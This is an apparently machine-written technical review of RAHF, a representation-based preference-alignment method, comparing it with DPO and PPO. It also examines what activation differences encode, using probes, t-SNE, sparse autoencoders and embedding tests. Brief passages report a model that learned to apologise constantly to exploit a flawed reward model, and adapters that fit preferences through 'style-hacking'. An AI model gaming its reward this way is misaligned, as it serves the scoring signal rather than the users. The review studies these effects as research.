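GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, is the only leaderboard benchmark that requires the model to write out a solution. RAHF-Dual's GSM8K score falls from 15.2 at an alpha of 5 to 9.3 at an alpha of 10, while its average on the other five benchmarks barely changes. This fits the idea that overshooting damages the model's writing before it damages its ability to choose between answers.

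RAHF-SCIT fits that idea less well. When alpha rises from 5 to 10, its GSM8K score goes from 16.6 to 17.1, even though its AlpacaEval win rate drops by 20 points. A model that had lost its fluency should write worse maths solutions too. The five worked examples in the GSM8K prompts may help the model write coherent solutions, or the stronger shift may exaggerate some habit that lowers GPT-4's ratings of open-ended answers but does no harm in arithmetic. Either way, a developer who chose alpha by the leaderboard average would pick 10 for RAHF-SCIT and get a noticeably worse chatbot.

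### Middle layers and upper layers

Liu and colleagues also kept alpha at 5 and moved the target layers down or up:

| Target layers | RAHF-SCIT: AlpacaEval wins | RAHF-Dual: AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 12 | 62.4% | 58.3% |
| 10 to 20 | 87.4% | 87.0% |
| 20 to 30 | 76.3% | 26.9% |

In layers 20 to 30, RAHF-Dual loses to text-davinci-003 nearly three times out of four. If Liu and colleagues are right that differences grow with depth, this is another case of overshooting. If the differences in these layers were three times as large as in the middle layers, an alpha of 5 would have the same effect here as an alpha of 15 there. A smaller alpha might prevent the collapse in performance.

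The idea that larger shifts make RAHF-Dual fail in the upper layers remains untested. Hidden states can also grow with depth, since each layer adds to the residual stream, and a larger shift to a larger hidden state may not be more disruptive. The failure could instead occur because fewer layers remain to turn an unusual hidden state into sensible text. To separate these explanations, researchers could choose alpha for each layer so that the shift is always the same fraction of the hidden state's length. If RAHF-Dual still failed in the upper layers, the size of the shift would not be the main cause.

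Liu and colleagues suggest that layers 2 to 12 gave weak results because early layers do not yet represent the whole input. An alpha of 5 could also be too weak for these layers if their activation differences are smaller. But training the middle layers at an alpha of only 1 gave better results, 70.3% for RAHF-SCIT and 73.7% for RAHF-Dual, so a larger alpha might not be enough to fix the weak results in the early layers.

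## Did the method beat RLHF and DPO in its original tests?

RAHF scored higher than DPO on most of Liu and colleagues' tests, but usually by small margins. Its lead over RLHF was much larger, mainly because their RLHF model did badly. The results date from 2023 and 2024 and come from models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

### The main scores

Liu and colleagues compared RAHF with four other training methods: supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, hindsight instruction relabelling (HIR), DPO, and RLHF with PPO. With each method, they trained the same base model, Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless conversations, on UltraFeedback. They also compared RAHF with the base model itself.

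| Method | AlpacaEval wins | Leaderboard average | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Toxigen accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | not reported | 54.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Supervised, preferred responses | 73.5% | 55.9 | 4.77 | 49.9% |
| HIR | 61.8% | 55.4 | 4.54 | 43.1% |
| RLHF with PPO | 44.7% | 56.2 | 4.78 | 48.6% |
| DPO | 83.7% | 56.5 | 5.68 | 59.3% |
| RAHF-Dual | 87.0% | 56.6 | 5.74 | 50.9% |
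| RAHF-SCIT | 87.4% | 57.3 | 5.51 | 67.5% |

MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories. Each question has a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the answers. Toxigen tests whether a model can distinguish harmful statements from benign ones.

### How much of the AlpacaEval lead could be chance?

RAHF-SCIT's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval is 3.8 percentage points, or about 30 of the 805 prompts. The standard error of a win rate p measured on n prompts is:

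standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error is 1.2 points for RAHF-SCIT and 1.3 for DPO. If the two errors are independent, the 95% interval for RAHF-SCIT's lead over DPO runs from 0.3 to 7.2 points. RAHF-Dual leads DPO by 3.3 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 6.8. The true intervals may be narrower, because all the models answered the same prompts and a prompt that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the others.

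The calculation doesn't account for differences between training runs. Training again with another random seed would produce a somewhat different model, but Liu and colleagues give one score per method. The lead also depends on an intervention strength of 5, since both versions score well below DPO at 1 or 10.

They repeated the test with Mistral-7B, using RAHF-Dual as the only version of their method. It beat the reference answers from text-davinci-003 in 94.2% of comparisons, against 91.6% for DPO and 87.2% for supervised fine-tuning. The methods ranked in the same order as before, but win rates this high mean the reference answers are too weak to separate them well.

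### Length bias

Language models that judge answers tend to favour longer ones, a bias that *RLTHF* (2025) calls well documented. AlpacaEval's second version therefore added a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers. It also took those reference answers from GPT-4 instead of text-davinci-003. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) reports the length-controlled rate because it agrees best with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers. Some researchers still use the raw rate. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) guards against the bias only by telling the judge not to prefer an answer merely because it is longer.

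Liu and colleagues report only raw win rates, without average answer lengths. DPO gave the shortest answers to two sample questions they printed. The DPO model used 18 words to say what sound level harms hearing, while RAHF-SCIT used 47 and RAHF-Dual used 86. For a question about when the circus was invented, DPO used 35 words, RAHF-SCIT 63 and RAHF-Dual 65. Two examples cannot establish a pattern, but RAHF could well produce longer answers than DPO, especially if the preferred responses in UltraFeedback tend to be longer.

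Length alone does not explain the win rates. The PPO model's answers to both questions were also much longer than DPO's, yet it had the lowest win rate. Its circus answer wrongly placed the first performance in Paris in 1485. Scoring the original 805 answers with the length-controlled method would show how much of RAHF's lead remains.

### The leaderboard and Toxigen

On the Open LLM Leaderboard, RAHF-SCIT's average is 2.3 points above the base model's. TruthfulQA, where the score rises from 42.7 to 52.3, accounts for 69% of that gain and 96% of RAHF-Dual's. Averages over the other five benchmarks are much closer: 57.4 for the base model, 57.5 for RAHF-Dual, 57.7 for DPO and 58.3 for RAHF-SCIT.

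DPO, like RAHF, can produce large gains on TruthfulQA. It raised the score to 50.5 in the same experiment. In *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024), DPO raised a Mistral-7B model's score from 43.0 to 53.2, its largest gain on any of the six benchmarks. RAHF's gain therefore looks typical of training on preference pairs, though slightly larger than DPO's.

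The averages are also hard to compare with other studies. Liu and colleagues report that their Llama-2 base model scored 73.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, while the Mistral model in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* scored 54.7% on the harder ARC-Challenge questions before DPO. Mistral did far better than Llama-2 on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, so Liu and colleagues probably used ARC's easier questions.

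RAHF-SCIT has the best Toxigen score by 8 points. RAHF-Dual is 8 points behind DPO and close to the 50% that guessing would give if harmful and harmless statements were equally common. Liu and colleagues conclude that their method did not harm the model's safety, but they give no Toxigen score for the base model, so readers cannot check whether training raised or lowered the score. A model that recognises harmful statements might also write them.

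### MT-Bench

On MT-Bench, RAHF-SCIT, the better RAHF version on AlpacaEval, trails DPO by 0.17 points, while RAHF-Dual leads DPO by 0.06. If scores for individual answers have a standard deviation of about 3 points, the average of 160 answers has a standard error of about 0.24. Both gaps are smaller than that, so they are weak evidence of a real difference.

Liu and colleagues describe the results more favourably, writing that on the first question of each pair RAHF had the highest scores in six of the eight categories and did notably better in reasoning, role-play and STEM. But the detailed scores in their appendix show a RAHF version ahead in only four categories (role-play, reasoning, mathematics and humanities), with each of the two versions leading in two. DPO has the best score in writing, extraction and STEM, and PPO has the best score in coding.

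Their appendix also contains an apparent misprint. It lists supervised fine-tuning's first-question average as 6.013, which would be higher than RAHF-SCIT's 5.925. But the eight category scores average only 5.16, and the overall score of 4.77 is consistent with that lower figure.

The Mistral results are much better for RAHF. RAHF-Dual averaged 6.06 and DPO 5.18, the clearest lead over DPO on any of the automatic tests. Most of the difference came from the follow-up questions, where RAHF-Dual scored 6.08 and DPO 4.81. However, DPO barely beat supervised fine-tuning (5.14) on Mistral, whereas on Llama-2 it had beaten it by almost a full point. Liu and colleagues carried over their earlier setup, so the DPO settings may have suited Mistral badly.

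### Human judgments

Six volunteers each judged 100 dialogues, choosing the response that was more helpful, truthful and harmless or calling the two similar.

| Comparison | RAHF won | Tie | RAHF lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAHF-SCIT against DPO | 41% | 38% | 21% |
| RAHF-Dual against DPO | 35% | 43% | 22% |
| RAHF-SCIT against HIR | 79% | 19% | 2% |
| RAHF-Dual against HIR | 74% | 21% | 5% |
| RAHF-SCIT against PPO | 88% | 11% | 1% |
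| RAHF-Dual against PPO | 88% | 9% | 3% |

If each row is based on 100 dialogues, RAHF-SCIT's net lead over DPO is 20 points, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 35. RAHF-Dual's is 13 points, with an interval from −2 to 28. The RAHF-SCIT result is probably the best evidence in the method's favour on Llama-2, because people, not GPT-4, compared its answers directly with DPO's. But people can favour longer answers too, and the responses the volunteers judged were not matched for length.

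The size of such a lead also depends on who judges. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), three teams compared a baseline model with one trained by supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The first team preferred the trained model in 35% of comparisons, the second in 49% and the third in 53%. The prompts mattered even more. The first team preferred the trained model in 64% of comparisons on its own prompts but only 18% on the second team's. Overall, all three teams still preferred the trained model more often than the baseline. Another panel might likewise find that RAHF-SCIT beats the DPO model it was compared with, but by a margin well above or below 20 points.

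### Were the baselines strong enough?

The PPO model won 44.7% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, almost 29 percentage points less than the model fine-tuned on preferred responses. Part of the gap may arise because Liu and colleagues appear to have started PPO from the base model, which had not been trained on UltraFeedback's preferred responses, while they gave DPO the supervised model as its reference. They also note that PPO is sensitive to its settings. A well-tuned run should not fall so far behind simple fine-tuning on the same data, so RAHF's large lead over this PPO model is little evidence that it beats RLHF in general.

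The PPO scores also weaken part of the argument for RAHF. Liu and colleagues cite their own experiments to support the claim that methods without a reward model lag behind reinforcement learning. In those experiments, DPO beat PPO on all four automatic measures, and supervised fine-tuning and HIR both beat PPO on AlpacaEval.

The DPO baseline is more credible, but Liu and colleagues may have held it back by training it with LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00002. *BA-DPO* (2026) found that, on a model with half a billion parameters, DPO with LoRA closely reproduced full fine-tuning at 0.000005 but went beyond it at 0.00002. It recommends a rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning "and no higher". The best rate varies with the model and batch size, so this does not prove that the RAHF comparison used a bad one, but trying several rates would have made the comparison more convincing.

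RAHF also had more data than DPO, because its second stage used a part of UltraFeedback that DPO did not receive. That stage needs only prompts and responses, not preference labels, so the extra data was less informative than extra preference pairs would have been. A fairer test would either give DPO that data too or split the data DPO received between RAHF's two stages.

### What did each stage contribute?

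Liu and colleagues ran two versions of LoRRA to test their argument that preference training must come first. Plain LoRRA skipped this training, while LoRRA-Pref used only the preferred responses.

| Method | MT-Bench average |
|---|---|
| LoRRA | 4.41 |
| LoRRA-Pref | 5.22 |
| RAHF-SCIT | 5.51 |
| RAHF-Dual | 5.74 |

Liu and colleagues found that RAHF also beat RLHF and DPO on AlpacaEval. The results support their argument, at least for a model with little earlier alignment training. But the preferred responses alone account for 0.81 points, or 61% of the gap between LoRRA and RAHF-Dual and 74% of the gap between LoRRA and RAHF-SCIT. The remaining 0.3 to 0.5 points could come from contrasting them with non-preferred responses, but a difference that small on 80 questions is weak evidence.

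The main results also allow a rough estimate of what the activation stage adds. The supervised baseline, trained in the same way as RAHF-Dual's preferred model, won 73.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons, while the complete RAHF-Dual procedure won 87.0%. The 13.5-point gain is far too large to be sampling error, but longer answers or the additional data could account for part of it.

### An independent comparison with DPO

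Liu et al. asked a colleague who did not know the method to install and run their code, and the results were almost identical. This suggests that the code works, but the rerun has the same weaknesses in its baselines as the original experiment.

*DSPA* (Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) provides more independent evidence. It compares its own method, which edits activations while the model generates text, with RAHF-SCIT and DPO on three newer models. Each method learned from only 250 UltraFeedback preference pairs. GPT-4o judged MT-Bench and a Llama-3 model judged AlpacaEval, so the scores are not comparable with the original ones.

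| Model | MT-Bench: base | MT-Bench: DPO | MT-Bench: RAHF-SCIT | AlpacaEval: base | AlpacaEval: DPO | AlpacaEval: RAHF-SCIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.91 | 3.91 | 3.71 | 17.5 | 15.4 | 19.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.39 | 4.10 | 4.63 | 21.1 | 16.5 | 22.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.12 | 4.34 | 4.52 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 23.5 |

RAHF-SCIT beat DPO on AlpacaEval with all three models and on MT-Bench with two of them. With the smallest model, its MT-Bench score was below even the base model's.

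This is encouraging for RAHF when preference data is scarce, but DPO had little chance to learn because it went through the 250 pairs only once. Wedgwood and colleagues list 64 passes for RAHF's first stage, although their cost estimate assumes two. With the full dataset of about 61,000 pairs, DPO on Qwen3-8B scored 5.52 on MT-Bench and 24.6 on AlpacaEval, above RAHF-SCIT's scores from 250 pairs. They did not report a run of RAHF-SCIT on that model with the full dataset. They caution that they did not tune DPO extensively. On both Gemma models, DPO scored below the base model on AlpacaEval even with all the data.

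RAHF-SCIT also damaged some of the Gemma models' other abilities. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short passage, Gemma-2-2B fell from 74.2 to 68.8 and Gemma-2-9B from 77.4 to 73.6. DPO left these scores almost unchanged. Liu and colleagues saw no such loss on Llama-2, and Qwen3-8B had none either. The cause could be heavy repetition of a small dataset, or the intervention strength of 5, which may have been too high for Gemma.

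### Is RAHF cheaper?

Liu and colleagues call RAHF computationally efficient and say it aligns models with fewer resources, but they report no training times, memory use or operation counts. Still, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) describes RAHF as faster than fine-tuning and says it needs fewer resources.

Wedgwood and colleagues ran the whole RAHF-SCIT procedure on Gemma-2-9B, which took 8 hours and 50 minutes on one Nvidia H200 processor and used up to 140.8 gigabytes of memory. They did not time DPO on the same hardware, but they estimated that RAHF-SCIT requires 4.47 times as much computation as preparing their own method, and DPO about 3.2 times as much. By these estimates, RAHF-SCIT requires about 1.4 times as much computation as DPO.

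The real gap is probably larger, because the two estimates use different text lengths. A forward pass takes about 2 operations per weight for each token, and a training step takes about 6. DPO trains on two responses per pair and also runs both through a reference model, so it needs 2 × (6 + 2), or 16, operations per weight for each token of length. The estimate of 3.2 corresponds to texts of 2,000 tokens, while the RAHF estimate uses 768 tokens in the first stage and 512 in the second. With 768 tokens for DPO as well, the operations per weight for one preference pair are:

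DPO, one pass over the data: 16 × 768 = 12,288

RAHF-SCIT, first stage, two passes: 2 × 4 × 6 × 768 = 36,864

RAHF-SCIT, second stage: about 7,900

RAHF-SCIT then needs about 3.6 times as much computation as DPO, or 2.1 times if its first stage also makes only one pass. The factor of 4 in the first stage comes from processing two responses under each of two instructions. RAHF may still need less computation than RLHF with PPO, but neither group compared their computation.

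### Does it resist noisy labels?

Liu and colleagues built RAHF partly to resist wrong labels, but they did not test whether it does. They never varied the amount of noise in the data, and higher scores than DPO on one dataset could come from many things besides resistance to wrong labels.

Researchers could test the effect of labelling errors directly by swapping the labels on 10%, 20% and 40% of the preference pairs, training RAHF and DPO on each version, and checking which method's performance drops more. They would also need to include a consistent error, such as always labelling the longer response as preferred, because RAHF's first stage would not average that out.

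The closest result is from Wedgwood and colleagues, who tested scarce data rather than wrong labels. When they cut the number of preference pairs for Gemma-2-2B to 100, RAHF-SCIT's MT-Bench score dropped sharply. With so few pairs, accidental differences between the preferred and non-preferred responses do not average out, and RAHF's first stage apparently does little to protect against them.

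## What does the activation difference capture?

RAHF's results suggest that moving a model's hidden states along its difference vectors can improve the model's answers, but they do not show what those vectors represent. The vectors could represent accuracy and helpfulness, a habit of writing long answers with headings, or mostly the wording of two instructions. Researchers also use "preference signal" for three different subtractions, each of which can capture different things besides preference.

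### Three different subtractions

| Subtraction | Where researchers use it | What stays fixed | What else can enter the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response under two instructions | RAHF-SCIT | response, user's prompt, weights | wording of the instructions |
| One response in two models | RAHF-Dual | response, user's prompt | drift between the models, and the instructions' wording |
| Two responses in one model | probes and most steering vectors | user's prompt, weights | length, topic and style of the responses |

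In RAHF-SCIT, both runs contain the same response, so its subject and length cannot differ between them. But the instructions' wording affects the hidden states even in a model that has never trained on a preference pair. A second subtraction would isolate what the training added:

added by training = (good − bad instruction, after SCIT) − (good − bad instruction, before SCIT)

If the difference was (0.2, −0.2) before training and is (0.3, −0.2) after, training added only (0.1, 0). Researchers could also replace the two instructions in both stages with meaningless labels, such as "mode A" and "mode B". Any consistent difference related to preference would then have to come from the preference pairs.

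Keeping the response fixed does not completely remove the effects of length and style from the activation difference, because hidden states also influence the text that follows. If SCIT has taught the model to write longer answers under the good-assistant instruction, the hidden states at the twentieth response token can differ in ways that lead to a longer continuation, even though the first 20 response tokens are identical.

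RAHF-Dual's activation difference also includes drift between its two models, which Liu and colleagues suggest as a reason for its lower leaderboard average. Researchers could measure this drift by training two models on random halves of the preferred responses and subtracting their hidden states under the same instruction. Because neither half is better, the result would be drift alone, and RAHF-Dual's difference should be clearly larger.

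When researchers compare two responses in one model, such as the two answers about the South African president, the difference in activations mixes accuracy with the two surnames, a cautious tone and a gap in length. Averaging over many pairs cancels the surnames, because they vary from pair to pair, but it does not cancel length. Suppose the preferred response is more accurate in 70% of pairs and less accurate in 30%, and is also longer in 70% and shorter in 30%. Counting each case as +1 or −1, accuracy and length both average 0.4, so researchers can't tell from the average difference which of them people cared about. PaLRS, a later method, uses this kind of difference to build steering vectors from preference pairs.

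### RAHF's own evidence: a t-SNE plot

Liu and colleagues examined the hidden states in one plot, which covers RAHF-Dual but not RAHF-SCIT. They gave the base model, the preferred model and RAHF-Dual's final model a prompt and a response with the good-assistant instruction, and gave the non-preferred model the same prompt and response with the bad-assistant instruction. They recorded the last token's hidden state at layer 22, just above the layers that RAHF targets, and used t-SNE to plot each state as a point in two dimensions.

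In t-SNE plots, the RAHF paper calls the direction from the base model's points to the preferred model's points "good", and the direction to the non-preferred model's points "bad". RAHF-Dual's points lie in what the paper calls an "even better direction". Because t-SNE plots are poorly suited to showing directions, this is weak evidence that RAHF extrapolates along a scale of preference.

For each point, t-SNE gives every other point a weight that measures how close a neighbour it is:

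weight = exp(−d²/2σ²) / (sum of exp(−d²/2σ²) over all the other points)

Here d is the distance between the two points and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The algorithm then arranges the points on the page so that each point's neighbours match its neighbours in the original data. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction by exp(−C/2σ²), which cancels, so the plot stays the same.

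Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this property to prove that a t-SNE plot cannot show how well separated the original groups are. Suppose points in the same group are 1 apart and points in different groups are 3 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 100 to each squared distance makes the distances 10.05 and 10.44. These barely differ, yet t-SNE can draw the same plot as before. Bergam and colleagues also prove that nearly identical datasets can produce completely different plots.

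Directions between groups in a t-SNE plot are even less reliable. *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* explains that the algorithm is designed to preserve local neighbourhoods, and that the arrangement of clusters in a standard plot often depends strongly on the random seed. Another seed could move RAHF-Dual's points to the other side of the base model's without any change in the hidden states. The "bad direction" also includes the effect of a different instruction, since only the non-preferred model's input contained the bad-assistant text.

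A more direct test would stay in the original 4,096 dimensions. Researchers could average two shifts over new prompts, one from the base model to the final model and one from the non-preferred model to the preferred model, and compute the cosine between them. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Two random directions would have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero 95% of the time. Hidden states are far from random, so a fairer baseline would be the shift caused by unrelated fine-tuning. Even a high cosine would show only that the adapter had learned its target, which could still be mostly style.

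### How well can a probe read preference?

If hidden states represent preference, a probe trained on them should be able to predict which of two responses people preferred. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, tested this on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The data came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless conversations, in which a person chose between two final replies. Kirin kept the language model's weights fixed and averaged its hidden states over the last 384 tokens of each conversation, then trained probes on 32,000 pairs and tested them on 8,000 others.

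| Method of picking the preferred reply | Correct on held-out pairs |
|---|---|
| Choose the longer reply | 51.8% |
| Combine differences in length and in the size of the hidden states | 52.9% |
| Linear probe on the difference in hidden states | 61.5% |
| Nonlinear network that scores each reply separately | 64.9% |
| Nonlinear network that reads both replies together | 65.6% |

Chance is 50%, so the hidden states carry a real but faint signal. The linear probe beats the rule based on length and size by 8.6 points, so a simple preference for longer replies cannot explain its accuracy. The probe could still rely on tone or formatting. Because the labels are noisy and the probes are small, these figures show what is easy to read from this model, not an upper limit on accuracy.

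Kirin also asked whether the model represents preference as a property of each reply or as a comparison between the two. A linear probe cannot answer this, because its score for a difference is always one reply's score minus the other's:

w · (h₁ − h₂) = w · h₁ − w · h₂

Here w contains the probe's weights, and h₁ and h₂ are the two hidden states. The nonlinear networks can test it, but reading both replies together helped by only 0.7 points (95% interval 0.0 to 1.4). Kirin treats the question as unresolved.

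The paper's first version reported much stronger results than these, 84.5% for the linear probe and 95.2% for a larger nonlinear evaluator, but both figures came from mistakes in testing.

For the linear probe, Kirin had turned each pair into two examples: the preferred-minus-non-preferred difference, labelled 1, and its negation, labelled 0. The examples were then split at random into training and test sets, so the two from a pair often ended up in different sets. For instance, if the training set contains (0.3, −0.2) with the label 1, the test set may contain (−0.3, 0.2) with the label 0. A probe that gives the first a positive score automatically gives the second a negative one, so it gets the test example right by having memorised the training example. Keeping both examples from a pair in the same set removes the problem.

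The same kind of leak instead lowered the score of a probe that labelled single replies. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply from the same conversation was in the training set with the opposite label. The probe tended to repeat the label it had learned for that conversation, so it was right only 21.75% of the time. The first version used this below-chance score as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison. With a proper split, the score is 54.9%, and Kirin has withdrawn the argument.

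The larger evaluator had learned to favour whichever reply came first, and the test always put the preferred reply first. Rerunning that test gives 94.9% accuracy, but reversing the order gives 19.2%, and averaging the scores from both orders gives 64.7%. The second version of the paper then understated accuracy because it cut off the ends of long conversations, where the two replies differ. This made about 8% of the test pairs identical, and they counted as mistakes.

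Other studies of preference pairs need the same checks. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) also uses mirrored examples to probe models before and after preference training. Such results are reliable only if both examples from a pair stay on the same side of the train-test split.

Kirin's results fit Liu and colleagues' view that a model may need preference training before its hidden states are useful for alignment. Running the same probes on RAHF's first-stage model before and after preference training would show whether the training makes preference easier to read from the hidden states.

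### Do preferred responses have similar hidden states?

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) wanted to improve reward models by giving them hidden states from the language model being trained. They first checked whether those states contain information about preference. They sampled 100 preferred and 100 non-preferred responses from UltraFeedback, ran them with their prompts through Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and averaged each response's hidden states over all tokens at five layers. They then computed the cosine similarity between every pair of averaged states, 19,900 pairs at each layer.

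Huang and colleagues found that responses with the same label had more similar hidden states than responses with different labels, and that the gap grew with depth. They conclude that deep hidden states "effectively capture human preferences". In 300 of these pairs of responses at layer 30, the more similar the hidden states were, the closer their scores were from a separate reward model.

A little algebra shows how much the first result can support. Scale every hidden state to length 1, and let m₁ and m₂ be the average states of the preferred and non-preferred groups. In a large sample:

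average similarity within groups = (|m₁|² + |m₂|²)/2

average similarity across groups = m₁ · m₂

gap = |m₁ − m₂|²/2

The gap measures how far apart the two averages are. As with a steering vector built from two sets of responses, any systematic difference between the sets can produce it. Huang and colleagues do not describe matching the sets for length, topic or style. If the preferred responses were longer or used more lists, that would also separate the averages. The comparison with reward scores has a similar weakness, since reward models can also favour length and formatting.

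Similarity can also reflect patterns other than quality. In the same paper, Huang and colleagues compared normal responses with responses that exploited flaws in a reward model. Average similarity was 0.75 among the normal responses, 0.67 among the exploiting ones and 0.45 between the two groups. In one case, the reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies, and the language model began to apologise constantly. Hidden states can evidently separate responses by such a habit, which is useful for detecting exploitation but makes a gap in similarity weak evidence that the states represent quality.

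### Style features and honesty features

To find out what preference training uses, researchers need to break hidden states into parts they can name. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende et al., 2025) does this with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few "features" from a dictionary of many thousands. Each feature is a direction in the hidden state, and an automated process describes it based on the texts that activate it. A description might be "paragraph beginnings" or "legal terminology".

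Ferrao and colleagues' method, Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small adapter at one layer. For each token, the adapter uses the hidden state to compute which features to strengthen or weaken. The autoencoder converts these changes back into a vector, which the method adds to the residual stream. They trained the adapter on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model and averages log-probabilities over the tokens of a response. They used Gemma-2 chat models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

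A language model then sorted the features by their descriptions. "Alignment" features concerned ideas such as honesty, safety and ethics, and "style" features concerned things such as formatting, punctuation and lists. With the adapter, the share of style features among active features rose by 155% in the smaller model and 256% in the larger one, while the share of alignment features fell by 44% and 54%, respectively.

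A feature can be active without affecting the result, so Ferrao and colleagues also ran a causal test. They switched off the adapter's changes to one category at a time and measured how much the preference loss increased.

| Condition | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
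| Style features switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both switched off | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Switching off style features raised the loss about 37 times as much per feature as switching off alignment features in the smaller model, and about 5.5 times as much in the larger one. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking", meaning that the adapter fits the preference data largely by changing presentation.

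The improvement from the adapter appears to depend much more on style than on alignment in the 2B model, but the evidence is weaker in the 9B model. In the 2B model, the adapter lowers the loss by 4.41, and 58% of that improvement disappears without the style changes, compared with 1% without the alignment changes. In the 9B model, the figures are 21% and 6%. More than half of the 9B model's improvement remains with both categories switched off, so that part must come from features in neither category. Some of the features the 9B adapter strengthened most have descriptions such as "medical/health statistics" and "proper nouns", which do not obviously concern style or honesty.

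Ferrao and colleagues then trained new adapters that could not change style features. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 56.1% to 60.1% in the smaller model and from 62.1% to 62.8% in the larger one. The larger model's loss was 2.62, almost as low as the 2.46 it reached with style features available. Preference data can therefore be fitted in more than one way, and the larger model mostly did not need style features to fit it.

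The study has two weaknesses as a guide to RAHF. First, its sorting of features is approximate: agreement with human labels ranged from 0.45 to 0.76, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ferrao and colleagues report, however, that style still dominates under pessimistic assumptions about these errors. Second, the adapters badly damaged the models. The 9B model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its score on the maths benchmark GSM8K fell from 75.7% to zero. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushed style features to extremes because SimPO has no penalty for moving away from the original model. RAHF's adapter is less likely to do this because it is trained towards a definite target for each hidden state. But RAHF's first-stage models learn from the same dataset and could easily pick up the same emphasis on style.

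Other work with sparse autoencoders has found more substantive features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) reports that features whose activity rises with human preference include one for ethical considerations such as privacy and respect, and another for structured technical reasoning. *SparseRM* (2025) looked for features that separate good from bad answers on TruthfulQA, and links four of the top ten to judging whether statements are correct. One of the four responds to "untrue remarks", but another responds to jokes and pranks, which are less closely related to correctness. TruthfulQA's answers differ mainly in truth, whereas UltraFeedback's differ in many ways, so the choice of dataset probably explains part of the contrast with FSRL. These examples show that such features exist and correlate with preference, but not how much a trained model relies on them.

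### Same words, opposite opinions

In ordinary data, a text's substance and its surface features tend to go together, so a method can succeed by tracking either. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, built a test in which the two conflict. They studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that similar texts lie close together, and tested whether a person's own statement lies closer to statements that person agrees with than to others.

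Each test item, called a hard triplet, contains a real participant's statement and two rewrites of it by GPT-4o, one that keeps the opinion but changes the words and one that keeps most of the words but reverses the opinion. In one triplet, the original begins "It should be legal" and says religion has no place in politics. The reversed version changes "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". The embedding model sentence-T5-XL gives the reversed version a similarity of 0.87 to the original, but gives the version with the same opinion only 0.82.

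| Embedding model | Correct on natural data | Correct on hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 8.2% |

The natural data came from 11 surveys and online discussions in which people wrote their own views and rated other statements. All four models score above chance there, and without the 875 hard triplets they would seem to capture some of what people agree with. The hard triplets show that most of this apparent ability comes from shared wording. Blair and colleagues explain the result by splitting each comparison into two parts:

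similarity margin = part due to opinion + part due to wording and style

Ordinary cosine similarity weights both parts equally. In natural data they usually lead to the same result, because people who agree often use similar words. When they conflict, as in a hard triplet, the larger part determines the result.

The vectors do contain the opinions, however. Blair and colleagues kept sentence-T5-XL fixed and used participants' votes to learn a linear map to 20 dimensions for each topic. The map reached 77.6% accuracy on natural data and 81.1% on the hard triplets, although it was never trained on hard triplets. Fine-tuning the embedding model on separate synthetic triplets also raised its score on the hard triplets, from 48.3% to 80.0%.

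Only the experimental design carries over to RAHF, because agreeing with a political opinion is different from preferring a chatbot's answer, and none of these embedding models is a chat model. A score of 60% or 65% on natural preference pairs can reflect the substance of the answers, their surface features, or both, and adding more pairs of the same kind will not show which.

### How to separate quality from style

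Length is the easiest factor to control. Researchers could keep only pairs whose responses differ in length by less than, say, 10%, or choose pairs so that people preferred the longer response in half of them. Either method would largely remove the effect of length from the average activation difference. It might also remove some of the difference in quality, because a longer answer is sometimes better for its extra detail, as GPT-4 judged in the vitamin D example.

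Testing on held-out domains checks whether the activation difference depends on topic. If it doesn't, a probe or difference vector learned from medical questions should still pick the better answer to questions about law or programming. The test is less useful for ruling out style, because headings, lists and a confident tone carry over between domains as well as accuracy does.

Style needs pairs in which it varies independently of quality. For each prompt, researchers could write four answers with similar lengths:

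| | Plain style | Polished style |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A | B |
| Contains a serious error | C | D |

With the letters standing for the answers' average hidden states, two directions follow:

quality direction = [(A − C) + (B − D)]/2

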